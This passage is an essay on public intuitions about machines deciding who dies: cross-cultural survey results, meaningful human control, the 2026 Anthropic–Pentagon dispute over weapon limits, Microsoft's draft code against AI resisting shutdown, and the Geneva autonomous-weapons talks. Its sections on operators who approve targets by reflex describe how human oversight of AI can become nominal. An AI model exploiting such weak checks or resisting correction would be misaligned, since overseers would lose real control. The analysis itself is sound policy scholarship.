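Crash dilemmas show larger differences, although they concern whom a machine should spare and not whether it should decide. The Moral Machine's researchers compared 130 countries that each had at least 100 participants, and grouped together those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Main members | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
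| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and social status |
| Eastern | East Asian countries such as Japan, and Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, for people of high status, for women and for the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

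The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences. Two preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters. Respondents moderately preferred sparing people crossing legally rather than jaywalkers, and weakly preferred sparing pedestrians rather than passengers.

The researchers also looked for national characteristics that correlated with these differences. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. People in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters. People in more individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives. These are only correlations, and the countries differ in many other ways. The participants were also volunteers who had found the website, so they may have more in common with one another than with other people in their own countries.

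In 2020 some of the same researchers published *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, which used three trolley dilemmas. Two were the cases from earlier, steering the trolley towards one man (Switch) and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it (Footbridge). In the third, Loop, the track with the one man on it leads back to the five, so they survive only because the trolley hits him and stops. On average across the countries, about 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge.

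People in all 42 countries ranked the three versions in the same order, but the level of acceptance varied a lot. People were less willing to sacrifice anyone in countries where it is hard to leave old friends and partners and find new ones (low relational mobility), especially Eastern countries. The researchers suggest that people in such places have more to gain from showing that they would never treat someone as expendable. A person makes the decision in all three versions, so the study can't show that people everywhere object to machines making it. It does show that cultures can rank cases the same way while differing in how much they support them, and the nine-country survey found something similar for military AI.

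### Who is missing

Jungherr and colleagues point out that their survey left out countries in active conflict, including Ukraine. It also left out Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which matter for the development of military AI. According to the research institute GIGA (2026), armies already use autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. The people who live there aren't in the nine-country survey, the four-country experiment or the Japanese studies.

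It is hard to guess what people in countries at war would say about machine killing. A Ukrainian may owe her life to a drone that needs no radio link to a pilot, and may also have to hide from a Russian one. Someone in Sudan may know such weapons only as a threat. Surveys in wartime are difficult but possible. GLOBSEC (2026), a think tank, included Ukraine in a 14-country poll with fieldwork in May. Refugees and people near the front line would still be hard to reach.

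This gap weakens any claim that people everywhere agree about machine killing. Sparrow's argument from respect depends on what an attack expresses to the person attacked, so the opinions of likely victims should carry more weight in that argument than those of Spaniards or Finns.

### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Even if people everywhere objected to machine killing, their agreement might not show that it is wrong. Arai and Matsumoto point out that a survey finding that most people think it wrong to torture the innocent wouldn't prove that it is. They cite three reasons the political philosopher Adam Swift gives for taking popular beliefs seriously anyway. First, a philosopher who disagrees with most people has reason to be cautious. Second, popular beliefs show which rules a society could accept. Third, some moral ideas may partly depend on what people believe, as Sparrow thinks respect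 does.

Only the first of these treats agreement as a sign of truth, and its strength depends on whether people reached their views independently. Imagine a yes-or-no moral question on which each country's public has a 60% chance of being right, and suppose we start with no idea of the answer. If nine publics independently give the same answer, the odds that they are right are:

(0.6 / 0.4)⁹ ≈ 38 to 1

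If eight of the nine publics copied the ninth, the odds that they are right are only 1.5 to 1. And if each public had a 40% chance of being right, and all nine independently chose the same answer, the odds would be 38 to 1 that they were wrong. Agreement therefore strengthens an intuition only if there is already some reason to trust it. Greene would say there is no such reason here, because nobody has much experience of machines that choose whom to kill.

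Public opinion in different countries isn't fully independent either. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about four kinds of story, including one in which AI overthrows its makers. Stories from English-language popular culture were familiar in all four countries, though India and Japan also had distinctive ones. Respondents knew little about the real technology, leaned towards a negative view of it and mostly wanted regulation. The study doesn't show that the stories caused these opinions, but their shared familiarity makes it harder to treat each country's opinions as independent evidence.

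People could also agree because their minds work in the same way. The 42-country study attributes the constant order of the three dilemmas to basic mental processes, not to local norms. A shared process may or may not be reliable. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, and we know this is an illusion because we can measure the moon. We have no similar way to measure whether a killing is wrong.

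The nine publics agree that the autonomous lethal system is the least appropriate of six uses. Someone who objected only because they expected it to make more mistakes would also rank it last, so the agreement is a good reason for designers to treat that use with special care, but much weaker evidence that such killing is wrong in itself.

### Does disagreement undermine an intuition?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between societies' moral codes count against the idea of objective moral truth. He thought it more plausible that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society than because they have seen a moral fact that other societies missed. Someone could make the same argument about crash dilemmas. If a Brazilian would have had a weaker preference for sparing the young after growing up in Japan, the preference may reflect where people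 grow up more than what cars ought to do.

The usual reply, which Mackie considered, is that people often share a principle but apply it to different circumstances. For example, jaywalking is a normal way to get to work where crossings are rare and nobody enforces the law. Someone who thinks reckless people should bear more of the risk can consistently blame a jaywalker in Munich and excuse one in a city with no crossings.

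Much of the disagreement about weapons may be about facts. If Chinese respondents accept autonomous weapons because they expect AI to work well, they disagree with Germans about a fact, and better evidence could settle the disagreement. Differences in willingness to use force are harder to treat as factual, because they involve values as well as beliefs about what force achieves. The disagreement over age also looks like one about values, since everyone knows that a child has more years left than an 80-year-old, but people give this different weight.

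When two sides disagree and neither has made an obvious mistake, each should probably become less confident. They should lose more confidence about exactly how much weight a car should give to age than about whether age matters at all, because most participants in all three clusters seemed to accept that it does, though many might have preferred equal treatment if the website had offered it. But the nine-country survey found far more disagreement among Germans than between the average German and the average Chinese respondent, so a German who becomes less confident on hearing about China should already have been less confident because of the disagreement within Germany.

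Sparrow accepts that conventions of respect vary between societies, so differences between countries would limit where his argument applies but would not show that it is mistaken.

### Should machines follow local rules?

A car could follow the average preferences of whichever country it is in. France belongs to the Moral Machine's Southern cluster, where respondents strongly preferred to spare the young, while Germany's ethics commission rejected any distinction by age. An elderly pedestrian would then be in more danger from the same car in Strasbourg than across the Rhine in Kehl. Speed limits also change at borders and affect who dies, but they don't single out the old.

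Some local differences are easier to justify. In a city where everybody crosses the road anywhere, a car should be designed to anticipate this and should not protect pedestrians less for doing it. Local preferences about social status are harder to justify, because a car that copied them would favour the rich most in the countries where they already have the greatest advantages. If a preference is unfair, its popularity in one country is no reason to build it in there. National averages are also a crude way to respect people's values when most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. For life support, a hospital can do much better by asking the patient in advance, or her family, than by relying on what people of her nationality tend to want.

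A car company that adapts its software to French values is adapting it to the values of many of the people its cars might hit. Weapons raise a harder problem, because the people who approve of them and the people they kill usually live in different countries. If most Chinese or American citizens came to accept autonomous weapons, that might show that their own army wasn't violating their conventions, but not that the people it attacked had accepted the weapons.

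That is a reason to want common rules for weapons even if countries keep different rules for cars. Governments disagree about the scope of such rules. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) finds that Chinese officials, officers and academics favour ethical frameworks based on national sovereignty over universal ones. But Stop Killer Robots lists 98 governments in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Those governments can agree on the rule without agreeing on why machine killing is wrong.

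## Who may turn public intuitions into design rules?

After governments agree on a rule, they still have to word it, and engineers have to build it into a machine. An engineer given the rule "A machine should not decide who dies" could add an approval button, remove a function or abandon the project. Each option would satisfy only some objectors, so whoever chooses has a lot of power over what the public's objection means in practice.

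### Matching the design to the objection

| Design option | Intuition it answers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse to build the system | A machine must never kill | Whether someone else will build it, and who dies without it |
| Require human authorisation | A person should decide on each death | Whether that person really decides |
| Limit the machine to advice | The judgement should be a person's from the start | Whether people just follow the advice |
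| Fix prohibitions in advance | Some choices are wrong whoever makes them | Cases that nobody thought to prohibit |
| Keep records and name someone to answer for the result | Someone must answer for a death | Whether the machine should have had the choice at all |

A person makes the final decision under both human authorisation and machine advice, but the two give her different starting points. An officer who authorises a strike approves or rejects a target the machine has already picked, while an officer who takes advice can start from her own view of the situation. A hospital could enforce this difference by requiring doctors to record their own opinion before they see the machine's recommendation. People are less averse to a machine that only advises, though some still want no machine involved.

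Fixed prohibitions, such as the German commission's rule against distinguishing between people by age, suit cars. They also partly address the fear of a machine that just adds up lives, because they rule out some options whatever the total. But they only work if the machine can recognise the cases they cover. For example, a drone that can't tell a white flag from a bedsheet can't reliably follow a rule against firing on people who surrender.

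Records don't answer the objection of someone who thinks no machine should have turned off the ventilator. But they are easy to keep, they work alongside the other options, and people who put outcomes first should want them too, because without records nobody can find out what the outcomes were. Refusing to build is the only option that fully answers the people Horowitz and Maxey call "moral instinct" opponents. Refusing gives up little if the machine is no better than a person, but a great deal if the machine is a car that has far fewer serious crashes.

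### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners ask for meaningful human control without saying how an engineer could tell whether a system has it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to turn the phrase into design requirements. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help someone doesn't meet the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but can't act on it.

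Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply the same two requirements, tracking and tracing, to the people and the machine together.

Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter for those reasons. To test for it, one asks what the system would do if things were different. For a commander who doesn't want to bomb children, the test is roughly this:

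1. If children were at the target, the system would detect them.
2. If no children were there, the system would not report any.
3. If the commander's reasons for attacking changed, the system's behaviour would change too.

A system can have an excellent record and still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone could make a similar mistake if the fighters in its training footage were usually standing near pickup trucks. It would perform well until it mistook a farmer with a truck for a fighter. Someone has to set a threshold for how reliable the system must be, though it doesn't have to be infallible.

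Tracing means that people can follow the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person needn't have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Airline pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Under this account, they have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to. If they couldn't have known about a fault, responsibility may lie with the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

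Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A driverless car could meet both if it reliably followed rules that a legislature had set, and if the engineers who released it understood what it could and couldn't do. Someone who thinks that no machine should ever choose whom to hit would still object to the car. So a machine can be under meaningful human control and still violate the public's intuition.

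### The operator who only approves

The reverse can happen too, when a human approves every action but is, in a phrase that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. These figures for two ways of approving them are invented:

| What the operator does | Time per target | Total time | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets attacked |
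| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies separate footage | 10 minutes | 167 hours | 40 | 10 |
| Reads the machine's own summary | 10 seconds | Under 3 hours | 2 | 48 |

Both operators comply with a law requiring a human to approve each strike. But the quick operator hardly affects who dies, so if the machine fails to track the commander's wish to spare civilians, her approval doesn't correct the failure. Her approval doesn't secure tracing either, because she had no way of knowing that the 48 wrongful strikes she approved were wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming someone who lacked the relevant control may be unfair and hard to defend in court.

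This worry is plausible. Jungherr and colleagues cite research that found that people monitoring automated systems can lose track of the situation and struggle to step in. They also note that time pressure in war may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

An officer with ten seconds to review each attack option an AI suggests might still satisfy the public. In the nine-country survey, people were more comfortable with AI that suggests attack options than with AI that attacks on its own, but they were probably imagining an officer who thinks the options over. An army that wants both public approval and fast attacks therefore has an incentive to use officers who decide that quickly.

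A useful rule on human authorisation would have to require more than a human's approval. It could guarantee operators a minimum time to decide and a source of information other than the machine, and protect those who refuse. Records would help to enforce the rule. If an auditor found that an operator had approved 998 of 1,000 targets, and that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, the auditor would know that the operator's approval was a poor check on the machine.

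Tracking requires a machine to follow the relevant human reasons, but the definition doesn't specify whose reasons those are, which could be the operator's, the programmer's or the legislature's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. An army that wanted to terrorise civilians, for example, could have excellent control of its drones.

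### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government argued publicly about who should set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic supplies the US military with its Claude models. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026), the company restricted their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance through its contracts and safeguards in the models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them "for any lawful purpose". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

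Anthropic's chief executive refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the limit on weapons: today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and without proper oversight such weapons can't be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops do. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. He didn't say that machines must never kill. His position is much closer to that of Arkin, who wants a moratorium until the weapons are good enough, than to Sparrow's. People who feel revulsion at killer robots may have welcomed the refusal, but Anthropic wasn't acting on that revulsion.

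According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The news site Common Dreams quotes him as calling the story "fake".

If both sides meant what they said, they agreed that Claude shouldn't run a fully autonomous weapon for now but disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the government to that. Anthropic may have doubted a promise that the Pentagon was free to change, and the Pentagon may have been unwilling to ask a company's permission if it changed its mind. Parnell also promised less than his wording seems to suggest, because even the operator with ten seconds per target counts as human involvement.

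A promise to stay within the law didn't rule out the use Anthropic was worried about. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, and an officer's judgement in launching the weapon may be enough. Senior officials must review many such weapons before anyone develops them and again before anyone uses them. That is a real check, but the department can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress.

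Amodei made a similar point about surveillance. He said the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thinks this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up.

### May a firm say no?

The obvious complaint against Anthropic is that nobody elected it, and voters can't remove its board the way they can remove a government that fights badly. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations their products would support, a few executives would have a say in how the country fights. Most people would be alarmed if a missile manufacturer designed its missiles not to launch at targets it disapproved of. Amodei concedes much of this, accepting that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

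On the other side, a company can decline to make something without telling others what to do, just as a doctor can refuse to take part in executions without abolishing the death penalty. Amodei acknowledged that the department could choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch without disrupting operations. Put that way, the two arguments are compatible, because the government still decides what it will do while the company decides only what it will sell.

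They came into conflict because the Pentagon threatened to do more than change suppliers. According to Amodei, it also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which had never happened to an American company, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Forcing a company to build a product, unlike dropping it as a supplier, takes away its freedom to refuse, and a government needs a much better reason for that than that the use would be lawful. An emergency might be one, but the government would find it hard to claim an emergency over a kind of weapon it says it doesn't want.

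The company's case would be weaker if nobody else could supply the technology, because its refusal would then amount to a veto. Anthropic was the first company to put its most advanced models on the government's classified networks, so the Pentagon would have had some difficulty replacing it, but Anthropic had competitors. How a company enforces its limits also matters. A customer can read a contract before signing it, but a safeguard inside the model may stop work in the middle of an operation, so an army can fairly insist on knowing exactly what will trigger it.

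One firm's refusal also does little for people who want no such weapons at all, since a rival may accept the work. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits that same week, according to Fortune. If every capable company adopted such limits, the weapons might not get built for a while. But the complaint about unelected firms would then become serious, because a handful of companies would have made a policy that no legislature had voted for.

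A company's freedom to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong doesn't extend to imposing risks on other people. Suppose a carmaker programs its cars to protect passengers at the expense of cyclists. It puts people who never bought the car at greater risk, based on its own moral views or marketing interests. "Nobody elected you" is a much stronger objection to this carmaker than to Anthropic, and it would be just as strong if the carmaker had reached its rule through sincere reflection.

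### A company's code for its own models

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI, from September 2026, would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The code would also forbid the models to help build weapons, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026). Microsoft says it will put usefulness and safety first "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability".

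The draft includes several of the design options. Its ban on helping with weapons is a refusal, and its shutdown rule keeps a human able to interrupt. It also says that AI should not present itself as having feelings, which would rule out a voice that claims to feel, like the one Bigman and Gray gave their medical computer. That seems right, because pretending that a machine can feel doesn't answer people who object to it because it can't.

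But the code's ban on helping to build weapons doesn't govern who may decide to fire one, and the code covers only Microsoft's in-house models. Microsoft consulted experts while drafting it, then invited public comment on the draft for six weeks. People who comment on a corporate draft are unlikely to be representative of the public, and the company decides which comments to accept. This process is tolerable for a code that mostly restrains the company's own products, but it wouldn't be a good way to decide how much risk cyclists should bear.

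### The Geneva decision

Common rules for weapons would have to come from a treaty, not from a company's code or one government's directive. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start work on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the work should take two years. Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

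Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, which they can do without committing themselves to a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that the talks ended without a treaty mandate after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The convention makes decisions by consensus, so every member can block a proposal. This protects small countries from rules that large ones impose, but it protects the countries building the weapons even more, because the states that most need restraining must agree to any restraint. Willing states could negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines, but it wouldn't bind those that stayed out.

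The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said the work should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it merely allows states to regulate. That gives public revulsion a limited role, mainly through the Martens clause. The process is more likely to produce rules on weapons that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers than on weapons that can but horrify people. Armies are already using autonomous weapons technology, according to Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, quoted in The New Indian Express. So for at least two years, the rules that matter in practice will be those of individual armies and their suppliers.

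### Asking the public

Some AI companies have asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and let them add their own. The researchers turned the results into principles that overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, then trained an experimental model on them. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to compare chatbot answers, checked their preferences against its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules.

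These exercises are better than guessing what the public wants. Letting people add statements also avoids the Moral Machine's forced choices. But the companies chose the topics and kept the right to ignore the answers, so the public could only advise. Neither exercise was about machines that kill. A company running one on that subject would have to decide whether to include people in the countries where the weapons might be used, and it has no obvious standing to make that decision.

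Americans don't seem content to leave such decisions to AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, while 9% were opposed. These questions were about AI in general, and they don't show whom people would trust to write the standards. "Independent" could mean a government agency, a professional body or an auditor that the company pays. Someone who distrusts AI executives might also distrust the Pentagon, and could have sided with either in February.

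Another answer in the same poll is more directly relevant to weapon design. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Human authorisation addresses only the second worry. An officer who carefully approves every strike doesn't protect against a government that orders the wrong ones. Limits on those orders have to come from someone other than the people giving them.
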